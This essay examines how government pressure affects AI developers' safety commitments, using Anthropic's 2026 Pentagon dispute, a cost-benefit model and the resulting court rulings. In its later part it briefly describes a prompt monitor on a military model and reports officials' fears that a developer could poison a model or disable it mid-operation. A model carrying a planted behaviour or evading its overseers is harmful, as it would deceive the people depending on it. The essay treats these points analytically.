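# How political risk to AI developers shapes their willingness to hold safety lines

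## Safety lines and political risk

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense told the AI company Anthropic to accept any lawful use of its model, Claude, or lose its place as a military supplier. Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the military, but it would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that pick and attack targets without a human involved.

The Pentagon wanted an all-lawful-uses clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the developer. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official argued that both categories of use contain a lot of gray area, and that the military cannot work with a supplier if it has to negotiate individual uses or if the model might unexpectedly block one. The Washington Times (2026) quoted the department's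 chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal.

A safety line is a limit that a developer publicly sets on its own conduct, or on the use of its models, for reasons of safety or rights. Anthropic's two limits are examples. Most large developers have set safety lines, largely voluntarily, so they can also drop them. A government that can punish a company for keeping a line gives it a reason to drop it, and the company's investors may give it another.

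### Four kinds of line

A usage restriction bars customers from using a model in certain ways. Developers publish most of these restrictions in a usage policy, though a big customer may negotiate its own terms. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the limits in the Pentagon dispute were contractual. The "constitution" on which Anthropic trains Claude does not necessarily govern the models it supplies to the military.

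In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each limit. He objected to surveillance mainly because of its effect on rights. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, so in his view the law does not yet forbid everything that Parnell's word "illegal" seemed to cover. His main concern about fully autonomous weapons was reliability. He allowed that they might one day prove critical to national defense and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them dependable, which suggests that this limit could be lifted if they became reliable enough.

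A safety framework is a published policy that binds the developer itself and links dangerous capabilities in a model to the safeguards they require. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It began with what the company calls if-then commitments, which require stricter safeguards if a model reaches a named level of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, for the stricter safeguards it switched on in May 2025.

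Twenty companies made a broader promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to set thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Eight of the twenty had not published the framework they had also promised.

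How firmly a safety framework binds a company depends a good deal on its wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing. A company can hardly break a promise worded that way, and outsiders could not prove it if one did.

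Governance promises concern who gets to decide. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both arrangements. A company files an S-1 with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, and the filing lists the risks to buyers.

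The last kind, a public position on regulation, fits the definition more loosely. It counts because a developer that endorses a law agrees to be bound by it. Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls far weaker. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, as Stelling and colleagues note, sets fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. A position on regulation can therefore help make breaking a framework commitment punishable by a fine. It can also provoke political attacks. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was scaring people into rules that would suit it.

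### Political risk can push either way

Political risk is the chance that acts of government, or hostility from officials, will cause a company to lose money, customers or freedom to operate. It ranges from a cancelled contract to retaliation, in which a government punishes a company's refusal or speech with a penalty that reaches beyond the disputed deal. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which excludes it from covered contracts. Judges have disagreed about the designation. One called it "unlawful retaliation" in August 2026 (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026), but an appeals court upheld it in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

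Anthropic's S-1, made public in October 2026, gives an unusually full list of what a developer fears from officials. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the listed risks as investigations, selectively applied rules, worse treatment in federal contracts, and visa trouble for staff. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also warns that the Pentagon fight could lead private customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

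Anthropic's warning should be discounted somewhat, because companies fill their risk-factor sections with everything that might go wrong, partly so that investors cannot complain later. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that SpaceX's filing also discusses the company's relationships with government. A risk factor is decent evidence that a company has noticed a danger, but weak evidence that the danger has changed what the company does. Anthropic said in its own filing that it expected to keep speaking out and backing political groups.

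Political risk may strengthen safety lines as well as weaken them. In June 2026, less than four months after the Pentagon demanded fewer limits on Claude, the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for several weeks. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. He was guessing about a competitor, and he thought such caution would discourage research. But it is plausible that a company expecting punishment for a reckless release would adopt limits it would otherwise have skipped, even though the risk of punishment for refusing the military gives it a reason to drop some.

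### What a company can do with a line

A company under pressure can hold the line, renegotiate it, drop it openly, or drop it by quiet revision.

Holding and renegotiating often go together. Anthropic held its two limits after months of negotiations in which it accepted every other lawful national security use, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. A developer can also keep its public rules and give one customer different terms. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift, for their Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. Whether that counts as renegotiating a line or dropping it depends on what the separate terms still forbid, which outsiders usually cannot see.

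A developer that drops a safety line openly announces the change and defends it. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it removed the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the removal as part of the policy's most significant update yet. The company published its reasons at length and logs later edits on a public page.

Quiet revision is weakening or removing a safety line without announcing or explaining the change. Stelling and colleagues found that two frameworks changed while they were scoring them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" show such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Throughout the framework, "would" had become "may" in xAI's commitments. Google DeepMind's framework had named three internal bodies that oversaw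 risk decisions, and the next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The earlier version had also defined one danger level partly by AI research going at twice its 2020–2024 pace, and the new version kept this criterion but removed the number.

The companies gave no clear justification for these edits. They may have had good reasons, since a company can tighten its internal practice while simplifying the public document, and some early commitments were probably badly calibrated. But a reader comparing the two versions can't tell whether the company changed its commitments because it learned something or because it became afraid to keep them.

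### Why the cause is hard to establish

Explanations do not always settle whether political pressure changed a safety policy. Anthropic announced its new scaling policy on February 24, 2026, the same day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and set him a deadline. But the Pentagon was arguing about surveillance and weapons, and none of its reported demands concerned pausing, so the shared date alone does not show that the company gave in to pressure.

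Anthropic gave three reasons for the edit: its tests often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and a single company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels on its own. One executive emphasized competition instead, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. New evidence, politics and competition would each have led to roughly the same edit, so readers cannot tell from the edit how much each contributed.

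Even the political item on that list is not quite political risk, because it reflects disappointment that the government failed to act rather than fear that it might. Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually require similar safeguards of everyone, but it concluded that Washington would not do so soon.

Competition and politics also tend to shift together. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists both among the strains on voluntary commitments: when one lab weakens its standards, the market rewards others for following, and a January 2025 executive order revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements. A developer that loosened its framework later that year was under both pressures.

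Companies also reverse themselves without pressure from officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising "a last resort" in 2024, and in January 2026 the company announced personalized ads. Abiri takes this as a sign that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient". Advertising is not really a safety line, but the case is a useful warning against assuming that political pressure caused a reversal. If a senator had spent 2025 attacking ad-free chatbots, observers would probably have credited him with OpenAI's decision.

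### Four checks on causes

Four questions help to separate political risk from these other causes:

1. Did the change follow a threat?
2. What reason did the company give?
3. Did companies not under threat make the same change?
4. What did holding or yielding cost?

Timing is the easiest to check but also the easiest to read too much into, as the coincidence of February 24 suggests. It also misses anticipatory compliance, where a company gives way because it expects a threat. Such cases may become more common. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling for the Pentagon could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. If so, some future concessions will follow no visible threat.

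A company's stated reasons for dropping a safety commitment deserve some suspicion, because they could hide political pressure or exaggerate it. A company that yielded to officials may not want its employees and customers to know, while one that already wanted to drop an expensive promise may blame Washington. A reason is more believable if it embarrasses the company, or if the company was already giving it before the pressure began. Anthropic's admission that its own tests could not show whether a model was dangerous is somewhat more believable because it is mildly embarrassing.

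Comparison with other companies is probably the strongest of the four checks when it is available. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks in 2025 with no reported government threat over those documents, which makes it more likely that Anthropic could have loosened its own without one. The military limits are harder to compare. The Pentagon pressed all four of its main AI suppliers for the same terms, so none of them can show what a supplier would have done without pressure. Owen Daniels, a Georgetown University analyst quoted in *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), said that Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to comply. They may have been afraid, wanted the business, or never objected to the terms. A threat to one company is also a warning to the rest, so a company that has not been threatened directly may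 still be under some pressure.

Comparing the possible financial loss with a company's revenue helps show whether political risk was large enough to explain a decision. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the company's run-rate revenue, meaning current revenue projected over a full year, at $14 billion that February, but notes that companies calculate the measure in different ways. Even if the whole contract had fallen within one year, it would have equaled about 1.4% of that figure, so fear of losing it could not have explained much had Anthropic given in. The possible loss from retaliation may have been much larger. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reported Anthropic's later claim that the government's campaign could cost it billions of dollars. Anthropic was trying to win a legal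 case when it made that estimate, which gave it a reason to emphasize the harm. Its run-rate revenue still reached $47 billion by May, though nobody can know what it would have been without the dispute.

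## How a developer weighs holding a line against dropping it

A simple model puts a disputed contract and the threat of retaliation on one scale, and shows how much a company would have to care about other things for refusal to make sense. A company holds its line if

V + (1 − q)B > m[G + p(1 − r)L]

The left side is the case for holding the line. V is what holding is worth to the developer in staff, customers and reputation. B is the value the developer puts on preventing the harm, and q is the chance that a rival supplies the service anyway. If a rival is certain to supply it, q is 1 and B drops out, because refusing prevents nothing.

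The right side is the cost. G is the yearly revenue of the disputed contract, which the company loses by refusing. L is the other yearly revenue that retaliation would put at risk, p is the chance of retaliation, and r is the share of L that the company recovers through courts or talks. So p(1 − r)L is the yearly revenue the company should expect to lose to retaliation. Multiplying by m, the ratio of the company's valuation to its yearly revenue, converts lost revenue into lost valuation.

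### Anthropic's figures in early 2026

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion that February, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Dividing that by its run-rate revenue of $14 billion gives an m of about 27. Businesses supplied about 80% of revenue, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*. That is roughly $11.2 billion. G is the contract's ceiling of $200 million, treated as one year's revenue.

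Nobody knows p or r. If both are 0.5, Anthropic's expected loss is a quarter of the exposed revenue. If 10% of its business revenue is exposed, L is $1.12 billion and the expected loss is $280 million a year. Adding the contract brings the expected loss to $480 million, and multiplying by m gives about $13 billion in lost valuation, or 3.4% of the company's value. If all the business revenue is exposed, the same steps give a loss of $3 billion a year and about $81 billion in valuation, more than a fifth of the company's value.

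This is an illustration, and I would not read either figure as an estimate of what Anthropic stood to lose.

It assumes that yielding would save the whole contract and remove all risk of retaliation. It also assumes that investors would keep valuing the developer at 27 times its yearly revenue whatever the government did.

The contract accounts for only about $5 billion of either total. With p and r at 0.5, retaliation outweighs the contract once more than $800 million of other revenue is exposed, about 7% of what businesses were paying. So a government probably has to threaten more than the contract to get a large developer to drop a line. A small developer that earns a third of its revenue from one agency might give in just to save the contract.

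V could plausibly have covered the smaller loss. If the other fifth of revenue, $2.8 billion, came from consumers, and V consisted only of extra consumer sales, those sales would have had to rise by 17% to offset the $13 billion and more than double to offset the $81 billion. Mathews (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that Claude became the most downloaded app in the Apple and Android stores after the refusal. But most of those downloads were presumably of a free product, and downloads are weak evidence of sales.

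The constant m is the shakiest assumption. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* gives a valuation of $965 billion and a run rate of $47 billion for May, which makes m about 21. In August, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reported that backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion, 43 times the revenue Anthropic had last disclosed. Keeping February's revenue and changing only m gives these costs:

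| Business revenue exposed | Expected yearly loss | Cost at m = 27 (February) | Cost at m = 21 (May) | Cost at m = 43 (August, expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.2 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | $9 billion |
| 10% | $0.48 billion | $13 billion | $10 billion | $21 billion |
| All | $3 billion | $81 billion | $62 billion | $129 billion |

Run-rate revenue also overstates what a company growing this fast has earned over the past year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), which would make February's m about 83. The retaliation term would barely change, because losing a tenth of revenue costs a tenth of the valuation whichever revenue figure is used. But the contract is a fixed sum, so its cost would rise from $5 billion to about $16.5 billion.

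Political risk may also change m itself. After the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's power to shut the company down as a difficulty for its planned share sale. If investors had cut February's m by a tenth for that reason, Anthropic's valuation would have fallen by $38 billion, nearly three times the cost in the 10% case, even if it had lost no customers. Any such markdown did not last, since the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on November 19 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

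In March, after the Pentagon had acted and p had in effect become 1, Anthropic's executives gave a court their own estimates of lost sales, reported in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales, harm reputation*. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, expected Anthropic to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and others who depend on the department. His company-wide estimate for 2026, "multiple billions of dollars", allowed for the chance that a given customer would read the government's order broadly. If that figure is $3 billion and Anthropic could recover half, the cost under the model is about $46 billion.

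The specific cases in the filings are much smaller. They include a lost sales pipeline of over $100 million, disrupted talks worth about $180 million, a paused $15 million contract and another cut by $5 million. If all of these deals had collapsed, the loss would have been about $300 million, less than 3% of February's business revenue. The executives were writing within days of the designation, so later losses could have been larger, but they had good reason to include their strongest examples.

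### Promises that few people read

Quiet revision changes the left side of the inequality. If outsiders notice a change only with probability d, yielding costs the company dV instead of V, and it holds if

dV + (1 − q)B > m[G + p(1 − r)L]

Suppose V is $20 billion, the cost of holding is $13 billion, and the company puts no value on preventing the harm. It keeps a line that everybody watches, but drops one if the chance of discovery, d, is below 65%. We should therefore expect it to start by dropping promises that few people read. For a promise to pause, which no contract depends on, the cost of holding would be the revenue lost by delaying a model, but d affects the decision in the same way.

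A company can lower d by leaving an edit out of its announcements or burying it in a long document. But staff and customers may punish concealment more harshly than an open change, so the loss from discovery could exceed V. An official who wants other companies to see the company give in may also not accept a quiet edit.

The same reasoning suggests a way to tell conviction from concern for reputation. A company that refuses a public ultimatum may be protecting its reputation (V), acting on conviction (B), or both. If it keeps an expensive promise that almost nobody reads, dV is close to zero, so B is the likelier reason. How a developer treats obscure commitments is therefore better evidence of what it values than how it acts in a famous dispute, though outsiders will find it harder to observe.

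### Promises that come due

A promise that was worth making can later stop being worth keeping, even if nobody has learned anything new. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed how it arises even for a well-meaning government that knows exactly what its policies will do.

The simplest case has two periods. In the first, people act on what they expect the government to do in the second. By the second period, those actions are in the past, so a government that picks the best policy from then on ignores how expectations of that policy affected them. As a result, the government usually won't want to follow the plan that was best at the start. It will still want to follow that plan only if expectations did not affect people's earlier actions, or if those actions did not affect the outcome.

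Patents are one of their examples. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who foresee this will invent less. A developer's safety promise is similar. Some of the reward comes early, as researchers join the company, customers trust it and legislators hold off on regulating it. When the time comes to keep the promise, V includes only the goodwill that the company can still lose, so keeping it may no longer seem worthwhile to the executives who sincerely made it.

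In their other example, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but would build levees if people did. People know this, so they build. Likewise, an official who expects a developer to give in under pressure has a reason to apply it.

If time inconsistency explains why developers drop safety lines, they should drop them when the lines start to cost money, and lines with outside enforcement should last longer. Kydland and Prescott blamed the lack of any mechanism that makes later decision-makers consider how their choices affect earlier expectations. The fines in SB 53 are a weak mechanism of this kind, because a developer can still rewrite its framework. A company that drops a promise because it learned that its tests were uninformative is not being time-inconsistent. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment fits both time inconsistency and learning of this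 kind.

### Backing down in public

V also depends on how publicly a company has committed itself. The political scientist James Fearon modeled the equivalent problem for governments in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, a crisis is a contest of endurance between two leaders, either of whom can attack, back down or escalate at any time. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a penalty from the public at home that grows the longer the confrontation lasts. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Visible differences in military strength have no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun, because both leaders took them into account before starting it.

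In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) later distinguished two ways of showing resolve. A leader can tie hands, by making a commitment that will hurt him only if he backs down, or sink costs, by spending money up front. Building safeguards sinks costs, because the company can't recover the money whatever it decides later. Refusing a request publicly is a way of tying hands. When Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's request, he made it more damaging to accede the following week. Reuters reported that by early March some of the company's investors had concluded that he could no longer be seen to capitulate without alienating employees and customers.

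Officials also have audiences, so a defense secretary who sets a public deadline will look weak if he lets it pass. If both sides commit publicly before either knows how determined the other is, they may get into a fight neither wanted. This suggests that private demands end in concessions more often than public ones. A developer that intends to hold its line has a reason to go public early, but doing so may raise p because it embarrasses the people who decide whether to retaliate.

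The evidence for audience costs among governments is rather poor. Snyder and Borghard looked for them in crises since 1945 in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of, and the public cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader had kept his word. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

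If the same is true of AI companies, V depends more on what a line forbids than on the company having promised it. Many people have views about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but far fewer have views about capability thresholds, so a developer might suffer little for dropping a threshold even if everybody noticed. The loose wording of most safety frameworks also resembles the preference for vague threats.

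### Demands that grow

The model treats the dispute as a single choice, but a government can make another demand later. The economist Raymond Vernon described how this happened to multinational companies in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. He summed up the government's attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler 2004) sets out his idea, the obsolescing bargain. A foreign company starts with the stronger bargaining position, because it has skills that the country lacks and could invest elsewhere. Once it has built its mine or refinery, it cannot take the investment away, which gives the government leverage. Local firms meanwhile learn to do the same work. The government then asks for more, from higher taxes to expropriation.

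Anthropic's position with the Pentagon resembled this in some ways. Anthropic was the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks, and it dates its support for the military to June 2024. A sole supplier can insist on its own terms. As rivals become able to replace it, q rises and the customer has less reason to tolerate those terms. OpenAI announced its own classified deal the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. Vernon's idea suggests that governments will reopen restrictive terms once a second supplier is available, and will demand more of companies that have more business to lose.

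But outside mining and oil, companies often kept their bargaining power with host governments. Eden and colleagues cite studies in which manufacturers, especially in high technology, did so by supplying a stream of new products that local firms could not copy. A developer that releases a better model every few months may keep its power the same way for as long as it stays ahead. Alliances also helped. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances at home and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had built none in Chile, got nothing.

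An American developer also differs from Vernon's companies because it operates in its home country. It can hardly threaten to leave, and its government can reach most of what it owns.

Repeated demands make yielding less attractive than the inequality suggests. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* makes a similar point about countries, which may accept a large audience cost for backing down today only if they expect the resulting peace to last. A developer that expects another demand next year would give up V for only a short reprieve.

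### Giving way before anyone asks

A company can estimate p without receiving a threat, so the model also covers companies that comply in advance, including by never adopting a line. Such cases bias the record because threats that work leave no visible punishment.

In a hypothetical group of ten developers with the same safety line, eight drop it quietly because they fear retaliation, two refuse to, and the government punishes one of the two. Only a fifth of the developers held the line, and a company that refused had an even chance of punishment. A newspaper reader, who sees only the two disputes, may conclude that developers are firm, and someone who counts one punishment among ten companies may conclude that the danger is small.

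Researchers who study audience costs face the same difficulty. Snyder and Borghard describe the argument that sensible leaders avoid bluffing when backing down would hurt them politically, so audience costs matter most where nobody can observe them. If so, the lack of visible cases is only weak evidence against the theory, but it isn't evidence for it. The same caution applies to anticipatory compliance, because anyone can use it to explain a missing safety line. Better evidence would come from internal documents, former employees, or a change that came soon after the government punished someone else.

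Customers too can comply before officials order them to do anything, which makes L harder to predict. According to Anthropic's court filings, a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the "situation" with the Pentagon, and more than 100 business customers wrote to Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

### Where the model is weakest

B has no market price. A board could in principle decide how much valuation it would give up to keep its model out of a surveillance program, but many people would reject the question. They would also reject the factor (1 − q), because they think it wrong to take part in something harmful even if a rival is sure to do it instead. For a company run by such people, q is irrelevant and the line is closer to a fixed constraint than to one consideration weighed against others. The factor can also be self-fulfilling, because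 if every supplier agrees on the assumption that another would, that shared assumption is the only reason q is high.

Boards do not compute in this way either. One investor told Mathews that Amodei's body twisted as he talked about the risks of AI at a fundraising dinner in 2023. He seems unlikely to have put a dollar figure on B. Others blamed the dispute on ego and poor diplomacy, which the inequality leaves out. Even people with money at stake disagreed about L. One investor expected no real harm from what was "really just one contract", while others feared for the company's sales to businesses generally. The model can still show which disagreements matter, and the one about L accounts for the whole gap between $13 billion and $81 billion.

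p also depends on how earlier targets behaved. If the first company gives in, officials learn that threats work and have more reason to threaten the next. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it warned that the designation would set a dangerous precedent for other American companies. A company that holds its line may therefore protect its competitors, but V doesn't include that benefit, so companies will probably hold less often than would be best for them as a group. Officials have to consider precedent too. If one supplier can decide which lawful uses the military may make of its product, other suppliers may ask for the same right, and punishing the first refusal may seem easier to officials than bargaining over all the later ones.

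Other developers could draw opposite lessons from Anthropic's case. Its continued growth suggests that L was smaller than its executives feared, but its defeat in the appeals court suggests that r is smaller too.

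## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the court rulings

The Pentagon was apparently a satisfied Anthropic customer until late 2025. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, which builds data software for governments, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, for help using AI across the department. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She ruled for Anthropic, but the government did not dispute most of the facts she relied on.

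### The terms before the dispute

Anthropic gave its national security customers looser terms than it gave everyone else. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy let military customers analyze foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as it always had.

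Those two bans existed only in the contract. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The company relied on the Pentagon to follow the terms and had no direct way to detect a breach.

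The Pentagon does not seem to have objected to the bans at first. While both were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 it also helped approve Claude for the most tightly controlled kinds of unclassified cloud work. Nobody there had recorded a supply-chain concern about the company before March 2, 2026.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

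In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two bans.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 until March 4. Amodei's objections were partly technical. Anthropic doubted the reliability of autonomous weapons and worried that a surveillance system built on Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

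According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". An officer would understandably dislike having to phone a supplier during an operation.

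On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand a general rule by instructing the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In the same memorandum, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". An exception for Anthropic would have contradicted the secretary's published policy, which probably made a compromise harder. Anthropic's rivals faced the same rule, and most were more willing to accept it.

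The argument also became public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He did not say that Claude was insecure or unsafe. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it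 from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

Hegseth also warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies' output for national defense. The Pentagon would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two bans. This would have been a very different kind of pressure, because a company cannot hold its line by refusing to sell and giving up the revenue if the government can compel it to supply the product.

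The two threats were hard to reconcile, because forcing Anthropic to supply Claude implied that the military needed it, while the other threat treated it as too risky to use. A government lawyer could reply that an essential supplier can also be unreliable, and that compulsion is meant for exactly that case. But officials who really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models would hardly want to force it to keep supplying them. Lin later counted the threat of compulsion, which the Pentagon never carried out, as evidence that officials did not fear sabotage.

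### The penalties

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

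A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude for any purpose, so a company that sells boots to the army couldn't use it to draft invoices.

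Civilian agencies quickly began cutting ties with Anthropic. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", the personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and part of the Energy Department issued stop-work orders. None of these agencies had been party to the dispute over weapons and surveillance.

A few days later, on March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic learned of this on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier he had written the memo justifying the designation, calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

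The email may mean that Michael never believed his own memo. Or he may have thought that a signed contract would remove the threat, since much of the memo concerned Anthropic's terms. But government lawyers later contradicted that second explanation when they told Lin that a contract would not stop Anthropic from secretly altering a future model.

### The Pentagon's case

Voters elect a president, who chooses a defense secretary, and Congress and the courts limit what both may do. Nobody elected Amodei, and a supplier that forbids a lawful military use is putting its own judgment in place of a public decision. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

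This argument does not depend on whether Anthropic's bans were wise, because another supplier with worse judgment could use the same power to forbid something the country badly needed. It also does not depend on the Pentagon wanting to do either of the forbidden things. The Pentagon said it did not, and an official can object to a supplier's veto without planning to do what it forbids.

Anthropic accepted much of the democratic argument. Amodei wrote on February 26 that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that a company may still decline to sell a product for a purpose it thinks the product cannot safely serve. Such a refusal leaves the decision with the government as long as other suppliers exist. The democratic argument therefore gives the Pentagon a strong reason to insist on its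 terms and buy from a company that accepts them, but a weaker reason to punish one that doesn't. The argument is more persuasive if only one supplier has a good enough model, because that supplier's refusal to sell comes much closer to a veto.

Officials also feared that a restricted model would fail when soldiers needed it. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that somebody had crossed its red lines. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

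During the lawsuit, the government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could access a running system. It never answered Anthropic's evidence that the company had no such access. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before any of the penalties, that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had asked about.

Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" future models before delivery. At a hearing on July 30, they said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026). This is a more reasonable worry. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, but tests cover only the situations that testers think of. Anthropic openly trains values into Claude, so a customer might fairly wonder whether those values would affect a military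 version in untested situations.

But the same opacity affects every large model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'. Its remaining objection was distrust of the company itself. A buyer is entitled to reject a supplier it distrusts, even for fairly weak reasons. The lawsuits were about whether the same reasons could support an official finding that the supplier endangered national security.

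### Two laws, two courts

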